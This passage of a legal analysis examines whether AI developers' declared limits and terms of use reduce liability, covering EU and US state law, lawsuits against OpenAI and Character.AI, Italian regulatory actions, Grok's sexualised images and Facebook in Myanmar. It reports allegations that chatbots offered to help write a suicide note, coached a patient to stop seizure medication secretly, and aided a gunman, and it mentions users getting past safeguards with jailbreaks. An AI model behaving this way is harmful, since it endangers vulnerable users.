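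The Commission therefore expects several measures against prohibited uses, including an exclusion clause, whereas for high-risk uses a consistent exclusion may be enough by itself. This may be because the act permits high-risk uses if somebody takes responsibility for them, but permits nobody to carry out a prohibited one. The 2025 guidelines are not binding either.

### Intended and foreseeable uses in the Code of Practice

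Everything so far concerns AI systems. Someone who publishes only a file of trained parameters has released a model, which others turn into a system by adding at least an interface. The act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Providers can show that they comply by using the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text published in July 2025. The European Parliament explains that only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity, so the code offers less legal certainty than such standards would. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign the code.

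The code's transparency chapter includes a form on which a provider describes either the uses it intends or those it restricts or forbids. The provider also lists the kinds of systems that others can build the model into and the kinds they should not, and supplies its acceptable-use policy or states that it has none. These entries record the provider's decisions, so a provider whose model answers thousands of questions a day in Swahili could complete them truthfully without mentioning Swahili.

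The code's safety and security chapter, which applies only to the most capable models, covers foreseeable use. Signatories have to test these models under realistic conditions. To test for deliberate misuse, the testers should be able to get as much out of the model as a real attacker could. They should also reproduce the settings in which they expect people to use the model, including settings where similar models are known to be used if the signatory can't rule out the same use of its own. A provider therefore can't limit these tests to the uses it says it intends.

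But the chapter covers only systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers that arise from a model's most advanced capabilities. Every signatory must examine four of them: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A model that gives wrong doses because its Swahili is weak presents almost the opposite problem, since the danger comes from a capability it lacks.

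### Colorado's move towards the declared use

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI statute. Developers of systems that played a substantial part in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. The duty covered known or reasonably foreseeable risks, but only those arising from the system's "intended and contracted uses".

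Foreseeability thus applied to the harm, not the use. Suppose a bank bought a tool for sorting customer emails and used it to reject loan applicants. The developer would have had no duty of care over the rejections, even if they were easy to predict. But it would still have had to give its customers a statement of the tool's reasonably foreseeable uses.

The act never took effect. The legislature delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went to federal court to block it. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that the replacement omits the duty of reasonable care.

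The new law, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, ties the developer's duty more closely to the declared use. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. Developers must document a tool's intended uses, rather than the foreseeable uses the 2024 act required, along with its known limitations and known harmful uses. The duty applies only to uses for which they marketed, configured, sold, licensed or otherwise offered the tool. Learning of a customer's use triggers the duty only if that use is "consistent with the intended and contracted uses", a phrase the 2024 act applied more broadly. A developer that discovers an out-of-scope use in its logs therefore does not have to document it.

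The legislature went further on discrimination suits. A developer is liable only to the extent that its customer used the tool in a way the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) calls this a significant change from the 2024 act. "Configured" refers to what a developer built, so a developer that ships a ready-made setting for ranking job applicants would struggle to disclaim that use in its terms.

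A general chat service is exempt from the statute if it meets two conditions. Nobody may contract for, advertise, market, configure or intend the service for use in one of the covered decisions, and an acceptable-use policy must prohibit people from using its output in them. The 2024 act had a similar exemption, but it required the policy to forbid discriminatory or harmful content. A statement about permitted uses is now a legal condition of the exemption, but it does not secure the exemption if the marketing contradicts it. Colorado's legislators and the European Commission reached much the same position on this point in the same month.

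The act leaves people's existing rights intact, expressly including those under product liability law, so a developer that the act protects from a discrimination claim over an out-of-scope use may still face a claim for a defective product.

Colorado's new act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date on 20 November, and the state attorney general kept it in October's draft rules, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The attorney general told companies that the office would at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which the Chamber considers too vague to plan around. The xAI case could delay enforcement further. The court barred the attorney general from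 enforcing either the 2024 act or its replacement over anything that happens until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

### Intent in Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. An earlier bill would have created duties of care like Colorado's, but the legislature passed a law based mainly on intent. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims" to incite or encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. It also prohibits developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, and must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

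A declared scope matters little under a law like the Texas act, because the state has to prove what the developer intended. Forbidding a harmful use gives a developer some evidence that it did not intend that use, but a developer that forbids nothing may be just as safe. The act also protects a defendant if another person uses its system in a prohibited way. What the developer knew matters only as evidence of its intent. A developer could know from its own tests that a model sometimes encourages self-harm, do nothing about it, and argue that carelessness is not intent. The act is therefore easy to comply with and a poor way of dealing with harm that nobody intended.

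### The Swahili speaker in Dublin and in Houston

Suppose the woman who got the wrong dose lives in Dublin and used the developer's own chat app, and that the postponed rules on high-risk systems already apply. The developer's statements about medicine matter more than its list of languages. Annex III covers the triage of emergency patients but not ordinary dosing advice, so the app would be high-risk only if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. If the developer has consistently excluded medical use and advertises nothing medical, it has no duty under Article 9 to manage the risk of wrong doses.

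The outcome is less certain for a developer that describes its app as an assistant for everything and never mentions medicine. An authority following paragraph 12 could treat dosing advice as part of the app's intended purpose. But it would also have to show that the app is a medical device, and after the wristband ruling, the developer's silence about medicine is probably not enough to show that.

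Advertisements that show people asking the app how much medicine to take would be evidence of a medical purpose under both laws, and would probably make the app high-risk. The missing language becomes relevant only after that. The developer could argue that Swahili lies outside the intended purpose, but it could easily foresee questions in Swahili, so it would have to evaluate the risk of wrong doses in that language and disclose what it found. It might not have to retrain the model.

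In Houston, the same developer with the same advertisements would almost certainly not have broken the Texas act, because it was trying to give correct doses and did not intentionally aim to make anyone harm herself. If its tests showed far more errors in Swahili than in English, the difference alone would not prove an intent to discriminate. The attorney general would have no case under this act, and an injured user would have to rely on product liability or other general law.

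Suppose the clinic starts using the model behind its messaging line to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first, and the model wrongly puts Swahili speakers at the back of the queue. The developer has never mentioned triage in any document, advertisement or contract, and has not configured the model for it. In a discrimination suit in Colorado, the developer would be protected because it did not offer the model for triage. In the EU, if the developer presented its system as suitable for any task, its silence about triage could make the system high-risk.

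## Checking how the defence has fared before courts and regulators

OpenAI has argued in a wrongful death case that a teenager caused or contributed to his own death by using ChatGPT in ways its terms forbade. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on that argument in this or any other case against a chatbot company. A Georgia court has accepted warnings as part of a defence to a defamation claim. Italy's privacy authority has acted against two companies whose products were available to people outside their stated limits, which concerned age in one case and territory in the other. Most of the other disputes have so far produced only accusations, denials and procedural rulings.

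### Adam Raine and the terms of use

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his family sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, product liability and negligence.

OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's or guardian's consent. Its rules also prohibited users from bypassing ChatGPT's safety measures or using it for suicide or self-harm, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. Under another clause, people used the service at their "sole risk".

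In their *First Amended Complaint*, Raine and Raine allege that their son began using ChatGPT in September 2024 mainly for schoolwork, as millions of other teenagers do. The chat logs in the lawsuit show GPT-4o, the model he used, discouraging him from seeking mental health help and offering to help write a suicide note, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. OpenAI's lawyers answered that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Both accounts could be true, since some answers in the multilingual tests described earlier opened with a warning and then helped anyway.

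OpenAI's answer, filed in November 2025, mainly disputes causation. Carrier Management quotes the company's position that a full reading of the chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the death, and that Raine had told the chatbot about risk factors going back several years. OpenAI relies on its terms as a fallback, pleading that to the extent that anything "caused" the death, it was Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT".

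Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for breaking its terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes a public statement in which OpenAI said the original complaint had used selective portions of the chats. OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

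The plea combines several arguments that a court would have to consider separately. The terms can show that a use was unauthorised, but not that it was unforeseeable. A ban on self-harm, like a warning, suggests that the company foresaw such use. The 100 referrals also suggest that the model detected the subject when it came up.

The age rule has a different weakness. OpenAI argues that Raine lacked a parent's permission, not that he was too young to use ChatGPT, so a jury might want to know what OpenAI did to check whether he had permission.

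The ban on bypassing safeguards is probably OpenAI's best rule, because someone who deliberately defeats a protection has done more than type a question. But it matters how easy the protection was to defeat, and the sealed transcripts are the best evidence of that.

The filing is weak evidence of how much OpenAI will rely on its terms at trial. Defendants usually list every defence they might want later, and OpenAI may decide to argue causation and say little about its terms. After the family sued, the company announced parental controls and alerts for parents when it judges that a teenager may be in distress. Those features do more to involve parents than a clause requiring their consent does.

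### The San Francisco cases

No court has decided whether OpenAI is liable for Raine's death. The Superior Court of California (2026) considered coordinating his family's case with similar suits, which means managing them together. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition to coordinate 12 cases and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026).

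By late July there were about two dozen suits, and the families' lawyers expected 50 or more. Microsoft is also a defendant. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that the litigation could last for years. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the families' choice of lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

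A defence based on the terms of use is harder to apply to some of the newer suits. In October the legal advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits that it expects will join the San Francisco proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint alleges that the chatbot began these conversations unprompted and convinced him that life was suffering. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*).

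At 15, Habib was old enough to use ChatGPT with a parent's permission. His father objects to that policy and asks what the purpose of engaging with children is. OpenAI forbids using ChatGPT for self-harm, but it has no rule against discussing Aristotle. If the allegations are right, the conversation began within the declared scope and became dangerous while still within it.

The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say months of conversation left them with psychosis. According to their lawyers, Hill longed to communicate with someone who had died and Works wanted a reliable source of information. OpenAI could tell Works that its terms warn against relying on output, but calling his use improper would be odd.

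### What other judges have ruled on so far

The best-known early ruling against a chatbot company did not concern its terms either. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the role-playing service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He was within the service's declared age range, which started at 13 for American users. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reports that the companies had failed to show, at that early stage, that free speech protections barred the suit.

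Conway also allowed the product liability claims to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than its ideas or expressions. A claimant needs this distinction to get past the mushroom guide case. But she was assuming the allegations were true, and the law professor Eric Goldman notes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that parts of the ruling could be decided differently once there is evidence. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the claims will not go before a jury.

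Two rulings against OpenAI in April 2026 were narrower still. In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a case about a murder-suicide, the company asked a federal judge to hold off because a similar case was pending in state court. The judge refused, as Courthouse News reported in *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The ruling settled only which courts would hear the claims.

The other involved a woman who feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account on 8 April, the day before she sued. A San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep it blocked for the time being and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Her lawyer said OpenAI had refused to act for months, while OpenAI said it had suspended the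 account when it first learned of the situation. The temporary order shows that a court can make a company act against a user while a case is pending, though it does not settle which side is right.

### The radio host and the disclaimer

The closest thing to a decision on a declared limit is *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided on 19 May 2025. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT wrongly stated that he had been accused of embezzling from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the foundation. OpenAI had repeatedly told users that ChatGPT could produce false information.

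In a November 2023 filing, OpenAI (2023) argued that Riehl had intentionally misused the tool, ignored repeated warnings and violated its terms of use. It also argued, more conventionally, that nobody had believed the statement and that Walters had suffered no harm.

OpenAI won on conventional defamation grounds, and the outcome did not depend on whether Riehl had broken the terms of use. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen the disclaimers, knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and had established within 90 minutes that this output was invented. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault and admitted that he had suffered no actual damages.

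The warnings helped defeat Walters's claim even though he had not agreed to them. This is consistent with the rule that a contract can't bind strangers, because the warnings did not work as contract terms. A false statement damages someone's reputation only if a reader takes it seriously, so warning the reader can prevent the injury to the person named. A wrong dose harms the patient whatever they believe about the chatbot's reliability, so a disclaimer can prevent that injury only by stopping someone from taking the medicine.

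The judge also rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent because it released a product it knew would make mistakes. On that theory, the judge wrote, a developer could not operate a large language model at all without being liable for every error. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done instead, and did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts to reduce errors industry-leading. Someone suing over medical advice would also need to show more than that the developer knew its model was sometimes wrong. They would have a much better case than Walters had if they could show a high error rate on a particular kind of question and a practical way to reduce it.

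Goldman thinks the claim was so weak that the opinion offers little guidance. He also points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard a court would judge it by. A year later, Tedone (2026) still thought the case raised important questions about disclaimers and reasonable reliance and was worth revisiting for what it left unresolved (*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

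### The shooting at Florida State University

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued OpenAI in May 2026, and Madison Askins filed a second suit in July. OpenAI's usage policies forbid using its services for violence.

Askins (2026) alleges in her *Complaint* that ChatGPT identified guns from uploaded pictures and explained how to operate them, discussed how many victims would attract national attention, and told the gunman when the student union was busy. She also alleges that OpenAI knew its product could produce dangerous outputs. An OpenAI spokesman denied wrongdoing and told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and had not encouraged illegal activity (*Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*,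 Associated Press report carried by PBS).

OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss one of the claims. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also invoked free speech, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a widow's reply that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. The court does not appear to have ruled on these arguments yet.

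OpenAI's foreseeability argument here is different from, and better than, the one in Raine's case. It concerns what the company knew about one man's intentions, and a developer can reasonably say that it did not know a particular customer was about to commit murder. Joshi made a more general claim, that OpenAI knew this would happen because it had happened before. Much will depend on whether the court considers this customer or users in general. A developer can easily foresee that some users will plan attacks without knowing which of the many people asking about firearms is dangerous. If the allegations are accurate, though, the whole series of questions was in one customer's chats, and the court may ask whether OpenAI should have connected them.

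The usage policy is of little use in such a case. The people shot had not agreed to it, and the gunman was unlikely to be deterred by the risk of losing his account. At most, the policy's ban is some evidence that OpenAI did not want its product used this way, which nobody seriously disputes.

### Medical and legal advice

Two lawsuits from 2026 concern people who allegedly relied on ChatGPT's medical advice.

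Bowen Wan was a 31-year-old software engineer who had controlled her epilepsy with medication for years. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure drug and told her to hide it from her doctors, and that she then died. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) reports that they sued in October. In a separate case, a Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung arteries. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that he sued in a California state court.

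In both cases OpenAI will probably cite the clause in its terms against treating output as a substitute for professional advice. If the Wan family can prove their account, it suggests a good answer. A general notice to consult a doctor counts for little once the product has told a particular patient to withhold information from her doctors. That advice was more specific and came later, in the conversation itself, while the notice was in the terms she accepted when she opened her account.

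Her parents also argue that OpenAI treated copyright as a hard limit but let users override its medical guidance. This is an effective way to attack a declared limit, because a company that enforced one rule will find it harder to say that enforcing another was impossible. OpenAI could reply that refusing to reproduce a song does the user little harm, while refusing to discuss medication would cut off many people who have sensible questions. That is a fair argument against a blanket refusal, but it is less persuasive as a defence of a plan to withdraw from an epilepsy drug in secret.

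Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois in March 2026, accusing it of practising law without a licence. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a woman who had settled a disability claim to try to reopen it, and helped her produce many court filings that the insurer had to pay lawyers to answer. OpenAI called the complaint meritless.

The insurer is another outsider whom OpenAI's terms don't bind. But its loss is only financial, and it blames the chatbot for the choices of someone who was free to ignore the chatbot's output. OpenAI has good arguments against the claim that don't depend on its terms. Its former ban on tailored legal advice could even help the insurer, as evidence that OpenAI had recognised the danger.

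### When the declaration is the accusation

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate lawsuits against OpenAI. The company cites its rules in its defence in the private cases, but the states allege that some of its public statements were part of the wrongdoing.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims, particularly to parents, that its products were safe. The states describe several things as a façade, including the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and without taking appropriate steps to identify which users are children. The alleged harms range from assistance with suicide and dangerous medical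 advice to poor tax advice. Iowa adds a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

An age limit can therefore create liability as well as reduce it. A parent who reads "13+" may take it as an assurance that the app is suitable for a thirteen-year-old, as they would with a film rating. If OpenAI meant only that it would not knowingly give younger children accounts, the states can argue that the label misled people. A cautious developer would state an age limit only if it could explain how it made the product suitable for users of that age and older, and how it keeps younger users out.

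The eight states share the same outside lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical, so as evidence the complaints are closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent assessments. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman in June, in the first state-led lawsuit against them, and its attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation, according to a survey of chatbot liability by Rinkerman (2026). In September the attorney general asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures, as Kveglis (2026) reported in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. This is a request, not a court order, but it goes far beyond anything a terms-of-use dispute could produce. A proposed federal class action, filed the day before the eight states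 sued, also concerns children's data.

### Italy: an adult chatbot and an absent company

Regulators can act before anyone proves an injury, which helps explain why they have reached decisions sooner than the courts. Italy's data protection authority has dealt with both age limits and territorial limits.

Replika is a companion chatbot made by an American company, Luka, which said that it excluded minors. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority found that the app had no mechanism to check ages and ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy. In April 2025 it fined the company €5 million. Luka's stated exclusion of minors did not protect it from the fine, because it had not verified users' ages at sign-up or afterwards. The authority also found several deficiencies in the age check that Luka had since introduced.

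The €5 million fine also covered Luka's failure to identify a proper legal basis for using people's data and its inadequate privacy notice. Nobody can therefore say how much of the fine was for the unenforced age limit.

DeepSeek made a broader claim. When the Italian authority asked the Chinese developer about its handling of personal data in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, although people in Italy were using its chatbot. The authority rejected the reply and, on 30 January, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. This was an urgent order at the start of an investigation, but it leaves little doubt that the authority disagreed that a company could avoid European law by saying it did not operate in a country where people could use its product.

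That June, Italy's competition authority took up a different complaint, that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its model could make things up. The case ended with commitments from the company, including warnings in Italian, and no finding that it had broken the law. Because commitments are a form of settlement, they don't establish that every developer must translate its warnings. But other regulators could ask for translated warnings too, a practical remedy that costs little for a company whose model already writes the language.

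### Forbidden images from Grok

xAI's acceptable-use policy forbade pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. In late December 2025 and January 2026, its chatbot Grok nevertheless produced large numbers of sexualised images from photographs of women, and some of children, at the request of users on the social network X. Elon Musk, who controls both services, responded that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

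By the policy's logic, the user was at fault for the forbidden use, but governments still took action over Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general sent xAI a demand to stop on 16 January. On 26 January the European Commission opened proceedings over whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before it deployed Grok's functions in the EU. Opening an investigation does not establish wrongdoing, and none of these steps decided what legal weight the policy had.

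By mid-January, X had restricted image generation to paying subscribers and then announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The company could therefore enforce through the product at least part of what it had previously asked of its users. The EU's new ban on systems that generate such images addresses the problem directly.

### The pattern in the decided cases

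Only a few of these disputes have produced a decision that bears on a company's declared limits or warnings. In *Walters*, the judge considered what one reader had seen and believed, and the warnings counted because they had reached that reader. The Italian privacy authority considered whether Replika checked ages and whether people in Italy could use DeepSeek. The companies' declared limits failed there because nothing in the products enforced them.

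That pattern fits the product liability rules, but the evidence for it is limited to decisions by one trial court and one country's privacy authority. The authority was also applying data protection law, which did not require proof that the chatbot had injured anyone. A judge in a wrongful death case could accept that a user's breach of the terms reduces the damages, or refuse to let a jury hear about the terms at all, without contradicting any of these decisions.

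Settlements provide little evidence of whether the defence works. Character.AI's ended a case before anyone tested the evidence, and DeepSeek's commitments came without a finding of fault. The pending suits show what the parties are prepared to argue, and their growing number mainly shows that lawyers think they are worth bringing. Some will probably end without a ruling on whether the terms matter, since OpenAI could win on causation or settle first. Anyone setting a limit now should treat the defence as untested and plan for it to fail.

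### The Swahili speaker's complaint

The developer in the Swahili case would have fewer defences than OpenAI had against the Raines. No rule forbade users to write in Swahili, so the developer would struggle to call the user's question unauthorised, though it could call it unintended. She also did not bypass any safeguard. If the terms told her not to rely on the output for medical advice, the developer could cite them, but it would face the same objection as in the Wan case if the model had confidently told her how many tablets to take.

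*Walters* would help the developer most if she had read and understood a warning about medical errors. Even without a warning, the developer could argue, as OpenAI did in that case, that knowing a model makes mistakes is not negligence. She would need evidence that the model's Swahili dosing answers were unusually bad and that the developer could have done something about them. The tests described earlier would provide that evidence.

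A regulator could act without waiting for her to be injured. If the developer claimed not to serve her country while answering thousands of people there, it would be in much the same position as DeepSeek. An authority concerned about misleading omissions could ask the developer for a warning in Swahili, which its product is able to write.

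## Deciding how much care is owed: knowledge, control and cost

Courts have barely ruled on declared limits, so anyone who sets or judges one has to work out how much care the developer still owes. The amount depends mostly on what the developer knows about use outside the declared scope, how much control it has over the model, and what it would cost to make that use safer. A declared limit affects this duty mainly by changing what people do, so a list of supported languages that no user reads has very little effect.

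### The case for letting a declaration limit the duty

A general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can test. *Unsettled Law* (2024) points out that it is unclear which precautions would be reasonable for a technology with so many purposes. Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023), who want stricter rules, oppose letting developers disclaim responsibility, but they accept in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* that nobody could easily imagine every use. They argue that a developer can look for sources of risk in its data and design before release without predicting each use. A developer can also test the uses that appear in its own logs, even if it can't test everything.

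Honest labelling arguably deserves a reward too. A developer has less reason to admit that its model is untested in Swahili if it would owe as much care as one that keeps quiet. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, proposed such a reward in its draft of the AI Act. Developers of general-purpose systems would have escaped certain duties if they "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses" in the instructions or accompanying information. But they would have lost the exemption if they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused", so it also depended on what the developer knew.

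Gebru and colleagues compared such disclaimers to privacy notices, which rarely inform people about how companies use their data. They thought a disclaimer buried in technical documents would give large developers an escape clause and discourage them from checking their models at all. This is a good objection to a language list in a model card, but a weaker one to a notice shown to users in their own language when they ask a question. A developer that provides such a notice deserves some credit.

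Users can also decide for themselves whether to rely on a machine, as the lawyer Brenda Leong argued about ChatGPT and medical advice. But they have a real choice only if they know something about the risk and have an alternative. Gebru and colleagues doubt that consumers can know enough about how a developer built its model to make such a choice. A Swahili speaker who gets a fluent answer has no obvious reason to suspect it is wrong, and she may have no pharmacist nearby.

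The last argument is that heavy duties could lead developers to block a language instead of paying to make it safe. The judge in the Georgia defamation case had a similar worry about making developers liable for every error. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), many developers argue that the benefits of AI outweigh even large risks. The paper calls it dangerous to assume that developers can predict the benefits accurately when their lawyers will say the harms were impossible to predict. Still, there is a realistic risk that developers will withdraw languages that bring in little money. That risk is a reason to keep the duty in proportion to its cost, but not to drop the duty whenever a developer leaves a language off its list of supported languages.

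### The case against

Gebru and colleagues' main argument is about control. Developers choose the training data and design, which the companies that build on a model usually can't inspect. A disclaimer would therefore pass liability to those least able to fix the problem. It would also let developers profit from a distant use "while evading any corresponding responsibility". More than 50 people and organisations signed the brief, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group that helped lead it. The brief is about regulation, but its reasoning also applies to compensation.

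Developers can argue that they owe less care in some cases. A developer that releases open weights can't see or stop later uses and may earn nothing from them, although it did control the training. Users can also take over some of the control with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. The developer might then argue that the jailbreak broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, because otherwise a developer could keep weak safeguards and blame whoever got past them.

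The remaining argument is that the developer can often reduce the harm cheaply. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes an American case from 1932 about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer can't excuse weak safeguards in Swahili by showing that its competitors' safeguards are just as weak.

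### What Facebook knew in Myanmar

Facebook spread through Myanmar much faster than the company developed the ability to make it safe in the local language. In 2012 about 1% of the population used the internet. After the government opened the phone market in 2013, the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and mobile operators let customers use Facebook without paying for data.

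Facebook users in Myanmar could post in Burmese, but the interface, including the tool for reporting dangerous posts, was in English, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). Facebook had one Burmese-speaking reviewer in 2014 and about four in 2015, when it had 7.3 million active users in Myanmar.

Facebook had plenty of warning about hate speech against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. Aela Callan, an Australian film-maker, raised the problem with a Facebook vice-president at the company's headquarters in November 2013. Two more people who knew the country gave talks there in 2015. About 700,000 Rohingya later fled a military crackdown and ethnic violence. "We were too slow to respond," Facebook's policy director for the region told Reuters.

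Cost can hardly explain the delay. Reviewers earned about $850 to $1,000 a month, so paying a hundred of them would have cost at most $1.2 million a year. Managers, software and the contractor's fees would have added to that, but Facebook's net income in 2017 was $15.9 billion.

Facebook then commissioned a study from BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) put the number of users at around 20 million and noted that local groups had raised concerns since 2012. BSR judged that Facebook was "directly linked" to the incitement through its users' posts, but had not caused or contributed to it. BSR applied the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which a company should act even if it is only linked to a harm. It also warned against overestimating Facebook's part, since protecting human rights is ultimately the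 state's duty. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the report "anodyne" and disputed news coverage that treated it as an admission of fault.

A developer whose model gives a wrong dose is closer to the harm than Facebook was, because its own product wrote the answer. But Facebook faced people who were deliberately spreading hatred, while most dosing errors involve no bad intent.

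Spending more helped. Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, reported for Facebook that it had hired 99 native speakers as reviewers. Of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar, the company found 13% itself in late 2017 and 63% in the third quarter of 2018. Neither figure shows how much hate speech it missed. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) followed 232 hateful posts on Facebook. More than half disappeared before the group reported them, though some users may have deleted their own posts. Over a third stayed up despite reports and appeals. The sample was not representative, but the results suggest that the problem is far from solved.

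No court has decided whether Facebook took enough care. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2017, but it has no jurisdiction over companies (Solomon, 2026, *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?*). In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by two Rohingya women. The court relied on Section 230, which generally protects online services from liability as publishers of other people's posts.

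The women had also complained about the English-only reporting tool, but the court held they had forfeited the point by barely arguing it (Goldman, *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*). They have asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposes the request (Law360, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). Section 230 would probably be less useful to the developer of a chat model, because the model writes its own answers.

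### Declaring less and serving the same people

Facebook had the same problem in other languages. In *Facebook's flood of languages leaves it struggling to monitor content* (2019), Fick and Dave counted 111 languages that Facebook officially supported, meaning it had translated features such as menus and prompts into them. It had translated its content rules into only 41 of them. Its moderators spoke about 50 languages, and its automated tools could identify hate speech in about 30. Amharic was supported, for example, but speakers who looked up the rules found them in English. Euronews (2021) later carried a report on internal documents in which employees complained that some languages still had no screening algorithms.

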